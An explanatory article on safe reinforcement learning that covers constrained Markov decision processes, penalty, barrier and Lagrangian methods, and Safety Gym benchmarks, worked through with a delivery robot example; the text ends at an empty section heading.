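# Hard and soft constraints in safe planning: rejection sampling, penalties and constrained policy optimisation

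## The problem of earning reward within a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The approach has produced superhuman play at Go and control of complex robots, but it is risky where mistakes do damage, because an agent that learns by trying things will also try dangerous things. After training, it will keep doing them if they earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field in which the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping unsafe events, such as collisions, overdoses or power cuts, within a limit.

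Designers keep an agent within a safety limit in two main ways: they can have the system reject unsafe actions or plans before executing any, or they can penalise unsafe behaviour in the objective that the agent optimises. Both methods start from the same description of the problem, and which one suits a given case depends heavily on what the limit requires.

### Policies and planners

At each step the agent is in some state, which for a delivery robot might consist of its position, its speed and the positions of the things around it. The agent takes an action, such as a motor command, and receives a reward as the environment moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. This set-up is a Markov decision process. The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to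 finish). Many papers also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

An agent can choose its actions with a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to a distribution over actions. The rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network until the return stops rising. Choosing an action then takes little computation, just one pass through the network. A planner instead uses a model of the environment to predict the outcomes of candidate action sequences, then picks one. It repeats this computation at every step, whereas most of a policy's computation happens during training.

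Planners for robots and vehicles mostly use receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead, for example, observes the current state, predicts the outcomes of many candidate sequences of 15 actions, and selects the best sequence. The robot executes only the first action. The planner then discards the other 14, observes the actual new state, and plans 15 steps ahead again, so the horizon moves forward with the robot.

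The planner discards most of each plan because predictions get worse with distance. An error in the predicted state at step 3 feeds into the prediction for step 4. Replanning from the observed state at each step clears the accumulated error. However, the planner still can't see beyond its horizon. A robot that needs four steps to brake but plans only three steps ahead will find no collision in any of its plans until it is too late to stop. Many planners therefore add to each plan an estimate of what will follow its last step.

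### The constrained Markov decision process

Safety enters the problem through a second signal, the cost, which is separate from the reward and records unsafe events. In the simplest case the cost is 1 for a step with a violation and 0 for any other step. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π, meaning its average over many episodes, and J_c(π) for the expected total of its costs. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

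maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget, the largest cost that the constraint allows. A policy that keeps to the budget is feasible. If there are several kinds of unsafe event, each can have its own cost signal and its own budget, and a feasible policy has to respect all of them. The standard reference is a 1999 monograph by the mathematician Eitan Altman, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the CMDP as the common framework for research on safe exploration.

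OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the same work, explains why the two signals are kept separate with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer who fixes the fine (the penalty weight) must accept whatever collision rate results, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the profitable choice. In a CMDP, the designer instead fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure finds the fine that produces it. A budget also directly expresses the saturation point that Ray and colleagues say safety requirements tend to have. Below that point, a further drop in cost no longer makes the system usefully safer.

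Ray and colleagues consider the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a kind of harm, the agent can do that harm and stay within budget, so the framework may only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They conjecture in reply that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals do. A cost for striking a person makes sense whatever the robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. This doesn't remove the objection, because guarantees about a CMDP cover only the events that its cost signal records.

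### Three routes and one budget

A small invented example shows most of what is unusual about the CMDP. A delivery robot can take one of three routes, and its expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.2.

| Route | Reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| B | 8 | 0.1 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 0 | Yes |

If the robot must always take the same route, B is the best choice. Route A earns more reward, but its expected cost is two and a half times the budget, and C is safer than it needs to be. However, B uses only half the budget, and a policy may choose between routes at random. Suppose the robot takes A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected cost is 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q), which equals the budget of 0.2 when q = 0.25. The expected reward is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5, which is 0.5 more than B alone. Mixing A with C would let the robot take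 A on 40% of trips, but the average reward would be only 7.

The result is an instance of a general fact about CMDPs. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, report Altman's theorem that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise. They link the need to randomise to problems with several constraints, but randomising is also needed in the three-route example, which has only one.

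The mixture may still be undesirable. On average, the robot takes a route with an expected cost of 0.5 on one trip in four, and the lower cost of the other three trips does not protect a pedestrian on that route. The mixture is feasible only because the constraint applies to the average cost over trips, before the random choice between A and B.

### Limits on averages, on probabilities and on every step

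*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations of the safety constraint from the literature. They differ mainly in whether the limit applies to an average, to a probability, or to every step.

The most common safety limit is a cap on average cumulative cost, as in the CMDP above. It suits quantities like wear or energy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. However, a cap on the average does not limit the cost of any single episode. An average of 25 violating steps per episode may mean 25 in every episode, or 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the other 39. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) likewise notes that even an optimal solution to the formal problem can satisfy the aggregate limit while individual trajectories break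 the condition the limit was meant to protect.

A limit on the probability of a violation has the form

P(at least one violation during the episode) ≤ δ

for some small δ. It fits events that nobody wants to count past one, such as a spacecraft crashing on landing or a walking robot falling over. This kind of limit is difficult to optimise directly, and researchers often replace it with a limit on an average. The replacement rests on a simple inequality. The probability that at least one step goes wrong can never exceed the expected number of steps that go wrong. If the expected number of violating steps is at most 0.1, then at least nine episodes in ten must be free of violations. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality to show that the average limit is a conservative substitute: any policy that meets it also meets the probability limit with the same threshold.

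The inequality is uninformative once the budget reaches 1, since every probability is at most 1. It also requires undiscounted costs. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a policy could crash that late in every episode and still have a tiny total. Limiting the probability of a violation also does not guarantee the same limit on average cost. Suppose that route A's expected cost of 0.5 comes from a 5% chance of ten violating steps in a row. A 20% limit on the probability of a violation would let the robot take A on every trip, although A exceeds the limit of 0.2 on average cost.

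Finally, the limit can apply to every single step. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) formulates this as a requirement that the state remain in a set of admissible states at all times. Kushwaha and colleagues list typical cases: a torque above which a robot arm breaks, a minimum distance between vehicles, and a maximum dose of a drug. A single breach may be irreversible in these cases, so limiting the average is not enough.

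In the three-route example, the robot earns less reward as the limit gets stricter. With a limit on the average over trips, it earns 8.5. If every trip must have an expected cost of at most 0.2, the robot can't take route A even occasionally, and it earns 8 on route B. If no violation may ever occur, only route C remains, and the reward falls to 5. Wachi and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, noting that formulations that require safety with certainty are usually safer but earn less reward.

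One intermediate formulation limits the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, which deals with rare disasters better than a limit on the overall average does. Another requires the total cost of every episode to stay within the budget. Wachi and colleagues show that this second limit is equivalent to a limit on each step, provided that the agent keeps track of its remaining budget. If the budget for an episode is 3 and the agent has used 2, its next action may cost at most 1. A method that checks actions one by one can therefore apply the episode limit to each action.

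A specification must also define when the limit applies. Some methods aim to respect it only once training has converged, while others try to respect it during training too. Wagner and colleagues consider only the finished policy and assume that training happens in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. Ray and colleagues expect that more agents will have to learn in the real world, because good simulators will not always exist, so they want the limit to hold from the start of training.

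### Two meanings of "hard"

Researchers use "hard" and "soft" to describe two different things about constraints, which causes confusion. Sometimes a constraint is called hard because it must hold on every step or every plan, however much reward a violation would bring. At other times it is called hard because the system enforces it by blocking whatever fails a test, whereas a soft method only penalises failures. Kushwaha and colleagues use the word both ways. They call limits on every step hard constraints, but they also say that the ordinary CMDP, whose limit is an average, treats costs as hard constraints. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) arranges methods on a scale by how they enforce constraints, with filters that keep the system inside a safe region at the hard end and penalties in the reward at the soft end.

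Strict requirements are often strictly enforced, but a designer can also pursue one with only a penalty. The usual method, which Kushwaha and colleagues mention, is to have any violation end the episode in a failure state with a heavy penalty. Wagner and colleagues instead set the budget of a CMDP to zero. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero, so the limit on the average becomes as strict as a limit on every step. Their algorithm pursues this target by ordinary optimisation, adjusting the policy a little at a time from sampled episodes, and it has no way to stop a particular bad action. On the harder navigation tasks it fell well short of the target, with violations in about a third of episodes on two of them, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is put into use.

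Hard enforcement can still allow violations. A filter that rejects every action it classifies as unsafe is hard in the sense that it never trades safety for reward. But it has to predict which actions are unsafe, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* notes that strict filters need accurate models to do so. If a filter misses one unsafe action in a hundred and the agent proposes 50 unsafe actions per episode, one gets through every two episodes on average. A filter can also strictly enforce a lenient limit. One that blocks every route with an expected cost above 0.2 will always block A and always allow B, and if each violation on B is an isolated event, one trip in ten along B will have a violation.

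It is clearer to use "hard constraint" only for a requirement that can't be traded off against reward, and to name the mechanism separately, as rejection or a penalty. A system described as having "hard constraints" might make violations impossible, or it might block only the violations it predicts.

### The Safety Gym tasks

Much of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from one family of simulated tasks. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released the original suite, Safety Gym, in 2019. In each task, a robot has to do a job on a cluttered floor without touching forbidden objects or entering forbidden areas. Of the three robots, Point turns and drives forwards or backwards, Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The three jobs are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button and pushing a box to a target.

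In the Goal task, the robot earns a small reward for moving closer to a marked circle and a bonus for entering it. The circle then moves to a new place, and the task repeats until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Hazards are circles painted on the floor, which the robot can cross without resistance but which incur a safety cost. Vases are small, light blocks that stand for fragile objects, and the robot must neither touch nor move them. Other tasks add fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The robot perceives all of these through simulated distance sensors, with one set for each kind of object. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path.

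By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact or entry, whatever the source, and 0 on every other step. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows violations on 2.5% of steps. Besides the final policy's return and cost, they record the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. A run whose average training episode kept to the budget has a cost rate of at most 0.025. A method that ends with a safe policy can still have a high cost rate if it committed many violations during training.

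Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added robots, camera-based tasks, tasks for several agents, and running tasks that reward the robot for speed but require it to stay within a speed limit. They kept 25 as the standard budget. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking, so scores from the two suites may not match.

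Each task comes in levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used to test ordinary learning. According to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot may hit without any cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase now incurs a cost. Level 2 is also more crowded, because the number of objects more than doubles while the area for placing them grows only from 3 by 3 to 4 by 4 units, according to the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*. Ji and colleagues trained the Point robot with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the cost signal, and it averaged 48 violating steps per episode at level 1 and 159 at level 2. Meeting the budget of 25 therefore means eliminating roughly half of the violations at level 1 and more than four fifths at level 2.

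Wagner and colleagues object to having a violation budget at all. They argue that if a violation stands for a catastrophe, no positive number of violations is acceptable, and that a figure like 25 turns the problem statement into another setting to tune. They are surely right about real collisions. In the simulator, the budget only tests whether a method can hold cost at a level chosen in advance. A method that passes with a budget of 25 has shown that it can control average cost, but it may still be far from avoiding every hazard.

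## Fixed penalties in the objective

The simplest way to discourage unsafe events is to subtract points for them. The designer chooses a penalty weight λ, and at each step the agent receives

r − λc

instead of the reward r, where c is the cost of that step. The constraint disappears from the problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy, and a planner can score its plans in the same way. Over an episode the agent now maximises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). Kushwaha and colleagues read λ as a price: an extra unit of cost is worth incurring only if it brings in more than λ units of reward.

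### One price for every unit of cost

In the three-route example, the delivery robot's choice depends on the price as follows.

| Route | Penalised score | λ = 2 | λ = 10 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 0.5λ | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| B | 8 − 0.1λ | 7.8 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Switching from A to B lowers reward by 2 and cost by 0.4, a ratio of 5 units of reward per unit of cost. Switching from B to C lowers reward by 3 and cost by 0.1, a ratio of 30. The robot therefore chooses A when λ is below 5, B when λ is between 5 and 30, and C when λ is above 30.

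No fixed weight singles out the best feasible policy, the mixture of A and B with a reward of 8.5. A mixture's penalised score is the weighted average of its routes' scores, so it can never exceed the higher of the two. At λ = 5, A and B both score 7.5, and so does every mixture of them. The best feasible mixture is then optimal, but so is always taking A. The formula r − λc doesn't include the budget, so it gives the agent no incentive to keep the cost at 0.2.

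The thresholds also depend on the scale of the reward. If the delivery company doubles the reward for every trip, the thresholds move to 10 and 60. A robot trained with λ = 8 takes route B under the old rewards and route A under the new ones, even though the penalty term is the same.

### Penalising only the excess

A designer can put the budget back by charging only for average cost above it. The agent then maximises

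J_r(π) − κ max(0, J_c(π) − d)

where κ is the weight on the excess. Let q again be the probability that the robot takes A instead of B. Up to q = 0.25 it pays nothing, so its score rises with q to 8.5. Beyond that point, raising q by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the reward and 0.04 to the excess cost. If κ is above 5, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the score peaks exactly at the 8.5 mixture. With κ = 6, for example, always taking A scores only 10 − 6 × 0.3 = 8.2. With κ = 4 it scores 8.8, and the robot ignores the budget.

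Any weight above 5 gives the same answer. A penalty that reproduces the solution of the constrained problem with a finite weight is called an exact penalty. This one does so because its slope jumps from zero to κ at the budget. Squaring the excess removes that jump, so a small enough violation adds almost no penalty. In the example, a squared penalty with weight 100 gives the robot an average cost of 0.225, and a larger weight shrinks the violation but never removes it.

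Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result for policy optimisation. Their proof uses the Lagrange multiplier λ\*, the weight on cost at which the constrained optimum is also the best policy overall. In the example λ\* is 5. If κ is above λ\*, a policy that exceeds the budget loses more than it would if its excess were weighted by λ\*. Even with the weight λ\*, no policy scores higher than the constrained optimum, which incurs no penalty, so every policy over the budget must score below it. With several constraints, κ has to exceed the largest multiplier.

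The theorem allows κ to equal the largest multiplier, and *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on constrained policy updates, repeats the theorem in that form. Equality isn't quite enough in the example, because at κ = 5 always taking A scores 8.5, the same as the feasible mixture.

The proof also assumes that a suitable multiplier exists. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, one exists if policies may randomise. If the robot must take the same route on every trip, however, no multiplier makes B the best choice while also giving its unused budget zero weight. An excess penalty still selects B, but only once κ passes about 6.7, a threshold that cannot be derived from a multiplier. Neural networks can represent only some policies, and training rarely optimises them fully, so for them the multiplier's existence is an assumption.

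### P3O: an exact penalty in a clipped update

The excess depends on an average over many episodes, so an algorithm can't subtract it from the reward at each step. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, builds the excess into PPO's update rule.

In each round, PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's average from that state. It then adjusts the network to make actions with positive advantages more likely. These estimates are based on the old policy, so they become unreliable as the new policy moves away from it. PPO therefore clips the objective. It computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and stops counting further gains once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

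P3O repeats the calculation for costs. It measures how far the current policy is above or below the budget and adds the predicted change in cost under the new policy. If the total is negative, the new policy should be within the budget, and the update is ordinary PPO. If the total is positive, P3O subtracts κ times that total from the objective. Where the clipped and unclipped estimates differ, P3O uses the smaller one for reward and the larger one for cost, so both estimates are pessimistic.

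The objective is defined even for policies that break the limit, so training can start from one. In a navigation task with separate budgets for hazards and pillars, the untrained agent exceeded the hazard budget but rarely reached a pillar. Once it learned to move faster, the pillar budget became the harder one to meet. By the end of training, the agent met both budgets.

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with other constrained algorithms over five random seeds. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running round a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region, with a cost limit of 50. P3O earned 254 at a cost of 46, while PPO with an adjustable penalty weight earned 190 at a cost of 28, far below the limit. In a second task, where a robot collected apples among bombs, P3O again earned the most, but its average cost was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5. That difference is well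 within the margin of error, but a penalty that is zero up to the limit does not push the policy to stay any distance below it, so ordinary variation will put some runs over.

κ is hard to choose because the multiplier isn't known in advance. A very large value would be safe if P3O could measure the excess perfectly, but it predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to κ. In practice, they rescale the advantages to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, after which a single fixed κ worked well across their tasks. However, *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a walking robot with a rescaled version of P3O and still has a separate tunable weight for each constraint.

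The corner that makes the penalty exact also makes it awkward to optimise. The penalty's slope jumps from zero inside the budget to κ outside it, and the best policy often lies at that boundary. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) replaces the corner with a smooth curve and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the violation. The smooth curve also applies a small penalty just inside the budget.

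### Log barriers

A barrier penalty keeps the policy away from the limit by charging more as it gets closer. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add the term

log(d − J_c(π)) / t

to PPO's objective, where t is a setting that the designer chooses. As the average cost approaches the budget, d − J_c(π) goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The effect is like a penalty weight that rises with the cost. With t = 20, an extra unit of cost is priced at 0.5 when 0.1 of the budget is left, at 5 when 0.01 is left, and at 50 when 0.001 is left.

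The delivery robot therefore stops short of the limit. With t = 20 it settles at an average cost of 0.19 and a reward of 8.45, because the marginal penalty on cost there is exactly 5. With t = 50 it settles at 0.196 and 8.48. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most m/t for m constraints. In the example this bound is 0.05 for t = 20 and 0.02 for t = 50, which is exactly what the robot loses. For a neural network, the bound applies to the clipped objective that PPO optimises in each round, so it doesn't directly limit how much return the finished policy loses.

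In their experiments, a larger t increased both reward and cost but slowed convergence. Because reward and cost both rose with t, they could find a good value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. They also loosened the limit in the apple-and-bomb task to one bomb per episode. The cost rose to about 1 under CPO, an algorithm that enforces the constraint within each policy update, but settled at about 0.25 under IPO. Both algorithms earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts. The barrier therefore kept IPO well below the limit with little loss of reward in this task, but in a task like the delivery example, where more risk always earns more reward, leaving part of the budget unused reduces the reward.

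The main weakness of the barrier is that the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. If the starting policy exceeds the limit, the objective has no value and gives the optimiser no direction to move in. This is common. In the apple-and-bomb task, for example, an untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, while the limit in the main experiment was 0.1. Zhang and colleagues point out that a barrier method then needs a separate recovery phase to bring the policy within the limit.

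### Penalties for failures that end the episode

When any violation ends the episode in a penalised failure state, the penalty has to outweigh any reward the agent could collect beforehand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives a penalty that is always large enough under its assumptions.

They begin with states that are not yet violations but from which no action can prevent one, such as a car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. They assume that a violation always follows such a state within H\* steps. After a violation, the agent receives −C at every later step, forever. The best possible outcome of an unsafe action is then the maximum reward r_max for H\* steps, followed by −C on every step after that. The worst outcome of a safe action is the minimum reward r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that every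 safe action beats every unsafe one if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max

For a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 0.106 per step. This is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 10.6, at the moment of failure. That is small compared with the return of 100 from collecting the maximum reward forever. Failure already forfeits all future reward, so the penalty only has to cancel the reward from the ten steps before it. That reward is worth at most 9.6 after discounting, which matches the discounted value of a 10.6 penalty ten steps later.

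The required penalty rises sharply if the rewards for continuing are negative. Suppose the rewards run from −1 to 0, as when a robot loses a point for every step until it finishes its job. The range is the same, but the lump sum rises to about 111, because the robot could otherwise stop losing points by failing. A longer horizon also raises the lump sum, to about 173 with rewards from 0 to 1 and 100 steps between the point of no return and the violation.

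The bound assumes bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also describes the optimal policy, which training only approximates. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, in which a safe action leads to failure with probability below p and an unsafe one does so within H\* steps with probability at least q. Their formula yields a workable penalty only if qγ^H\* is greater than p. If the two kinds of action have similar risks, raising the penalty lowers the value of both almost equally.

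Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) also handle random outcomes in *ROSARL*, for tasks without discounting. Their penalty is the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected episode and divided by the environment's controllability, a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Controllability is 1 when outcomes are fully predictable and approaches 0 as they come to depend only on chance, so the penalty can grow without limit. They present this value as the exact threshold for safe behaviour, but a smaller penalty was enough in some versions of their four-state example, so it is better understood as a sufficient penalty, like the one from Thomas and colleagues.

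### Too small and too large

When the penalty weight is too small, violating the constraint still gives a higher return than satisfying it. In the four-state example in *ROSARL*, the agent loses one point per step, and an unsafe state is closer to the start than the goal is. When outcomes are predictable and the penalty for the unsafe state is below two points, the optimal policy enters that state because doing so ends the episode sooner. Better training can't fix this, since the policy is already optimal for the given reward.

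When the weight is too large, the agent may become timid, as the delivery robot does when it takes route C, and learning can slow down. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava from 0 to 5 on a small grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed convergence. When Thomas and colleagues trained simulated walking robots, a larger penalty C led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the robots took longer to earn reward.

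Large penalties for rare events also make it hard to estimate the value of an action. Suppose an action has a 1% chance per episode of causing a failure with a penalty of 1,000, so its expected penalty is 10. More than a third of 100-episode batches will contain no failure, making the action look 10 points better than it is. A batch with three failures will make it look 20 points worse. If ordinary returns are around 10, the policy could swing between too risky and too cautious from one batch to the next. The two experiments above measured slower learning, not this instability, so they don't show how much it matters in practice.

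The same trade-off appears in recent work. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with several fixed penalty weights on a simple task where an object on a line earned the most reward outside its safe zone. The weights produced different compromises between safety and return. With a weight of 100, PPO did as well as any method at limiting harm when a violation was unavoidable. On a Safety Gym task with a car, however, the penalised policies committed violations even though every starting state was safe.

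### A constant penalty in the Recovery RL experiments

Despite these problems, a constant penalty can compete well with more elaborate methods. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) compared them on six simulated tasks. In three, the agent steered a point past obstacles or through a maze. In another, it navigated a maze that it saw only through images. In the other two, a robot arm had to pull a block out of a group without toppling the others. Any violation ended the episode.

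Their own method, Recovery RL, trains a task policy to pursue reward and a recovery policy to steer the agent back to safety. A safety critic, a learned function, estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation, and the recovery policy takes over if the estimate is above a threshold. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of violations, so the agent has less to learn by causing accidents.

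The reward-penalty baseline subtracted a constant from the reward at each violation and had no safety critic or recorded examples. The other constrained methods all received a critic trained on 8,000 to 20,000 recorded steps per task, of which 363 to 3,466 contained violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues still kept the baseline in the comparison for its "surprising efficacy and simplicity".

The fixed penalty did worse than Recovery RL. The researchers scored each method by adding one to its total successes and to its total violations during training, then dividing the first by the second. Averaged over ten runs per task, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. This ratio strongly favours caution. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, the same as one with 109 successes and 9 violations. But in the block task, where the researchers also reported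 the two totals separately, the version of Recovery RL that planned its recoveries with a learned model had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

Recovery RL needed good recorded data and a capable recovery policy. On the block task, it still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but got worse with fewer. At least 95% of its violations on that task happened when the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it. On a real surgical robot that worked from camera images, Recovery RL scored three times higher than the next best method, but all of its violations there happened while the task policy was still in control.

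The constant penalty also needed careful tuning. The best weights were 1,000 and 3,000 on the two obstacle courses, 50 in the maze and on the basic block task, 25 on the block task with a moving obstacle, and 20 in the image maze. The largest was 150 times the smallest, and on the basic block task the results changed considerably with the weight. Finding the right value in a simulator takes only computing time, but on a real robot each candidate weight would require a separate training run, with more violations each time.

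## Penalty weights that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight within a single training run, so it doesn't need a separate run for each candidate weight. It raises the weight when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

### The saddle-point problem

The method combines reward, cost and budget in one expression, the Lagrangian:

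L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ can't be negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises the penalised return, J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). The budget d affects only the choice of λ.

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the adversary can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without limit. If the policy is feasible, the adversary can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_r(π). The policy that does best against this adversary therefore solves the CMDP.

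That order is awkward for an algorithm, because every policy over the budget scores minus infinity, however small its excess. The Lagrangian method reverses the order and fixes λ first:

minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over π of L(π, λ)

The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, and the outer problem is to find one multiplier per constraint. The goal is a saddle point, a policy and multiplier at which changing only the policy can't raise L and changing only the multiplier can't lower it.

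The algorithm alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy on r − λc. It then measures the policy's average cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose the delivery robot starts with λ = 4 and η = 10, and each policy update finds the best route for the current multiplier. A and B tie at λ = 5, and the robot then takes B.

| Round | λ | Route | Cost minus budget | Change in λ |
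|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A | 0.3 | +3 |
| 2 | 7 | B | −0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | B | −0.1 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | B | −0.1 | −1 |

After four rounds the multiplier is back at 4 and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, cost averages 0.2 and reward averages 8.5, as in the best feasible mixture. However, no single policy in the run is that mixture. Route A exceeds the budget, and route B gives up 0.5 of reward. A designer who keeps the latest policy gets either route A or route B, depending on when training stops.

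A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With η = 1, the multiplier settles into a cycle of 4.9, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0, but the robot still takes A once and B three times per cycle. It also takes A in each of the first four rounds, because the multiplier hasn't yet passed 5.

The average cost ends up near or below the limit because the multiplier adds up the excess from each round. After K rounds, the average excess is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK), which shrinks towards zero as long as the multiplier stays bounded. To benefit from this, the designer has to save the policies from the whole run and pick one at random before each trip. Rounds below the limit also offset rounds above it, and many published regret bounds on the total violation over a run allow the same cancellation.

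### Strong duality

Reversing the order of the two optimisations could change the answer. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is at least the best feasible reward, because the term −λ(J_c(π) − d) is never negative for a feasible policy. The smallest of these maxima is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward. The difference between the two is called the duality gap. In the example, the maximum of L is 8.8 at λ = 4, 8.5 at λ = 5 and 8.6 at λ = 6. The smallest value, 8.5, equals the reward of the best mixture, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to take the same route on every trip, the best feasible reward would be 8 and the gap would be 0.5.

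Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, a property called strong duality. This is not obvious, because the return is a complicated function of the policy, and such optimisation problems usually have a gap. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some policy, so the agent can always achieve a compromise between two policies, as the robot does by mixing A and B.

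The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and the policy must be free to use any distribution over actions. It also requires Slater's condition, that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. A budget of zero, which Wagner and colleagues use to rule out violations, fails this condition because no policy can have a negative cost. With a zero budget, the multiplier can only rise or stay the same.

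Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network can match any policy to within an error ε in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use are less flexible than the theorem assumes, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A network that outputs a single mean and variance can't represent a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

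They illustrated the theory on a grid where an agent can reach its goal over a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the inner problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With only one small policy update per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and only roughly approached zero. Coarser policies, which treated groups of neighbouring squares alike, had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned to complete the task.

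Strong duality does not guarantee that the final policy is safe, because it concerns only the value of L, and a policy that always takes A also achieves that value at λ = 5. The convergence theorem that Paternain and colleagues prove for the alternating algorithm does not guarantee safety either, since it bounds the maximum of L at the last multiplier but not the cost of the last policy. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning solves each inner problem to within a fixed error.

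*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses the problem by making the multiplier an input to the policy. A single network can then learn to take A when the multiplier is low and B when it is high. If the multiplier keeps changing while the robot works, the robot reproduces the mixture.

Policies produced during training are not guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) observe in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints during training, because the multiplier may still be too low even while it is moving in the right direction. The method also learns from violations even when engineers already know which actions are unsafe. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) instead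 used such knowledge to pretrain a network that generates feasible actions. Their agents outperformed Lagrangian baselines at positioning a robot arm and at planning paths.

### RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian

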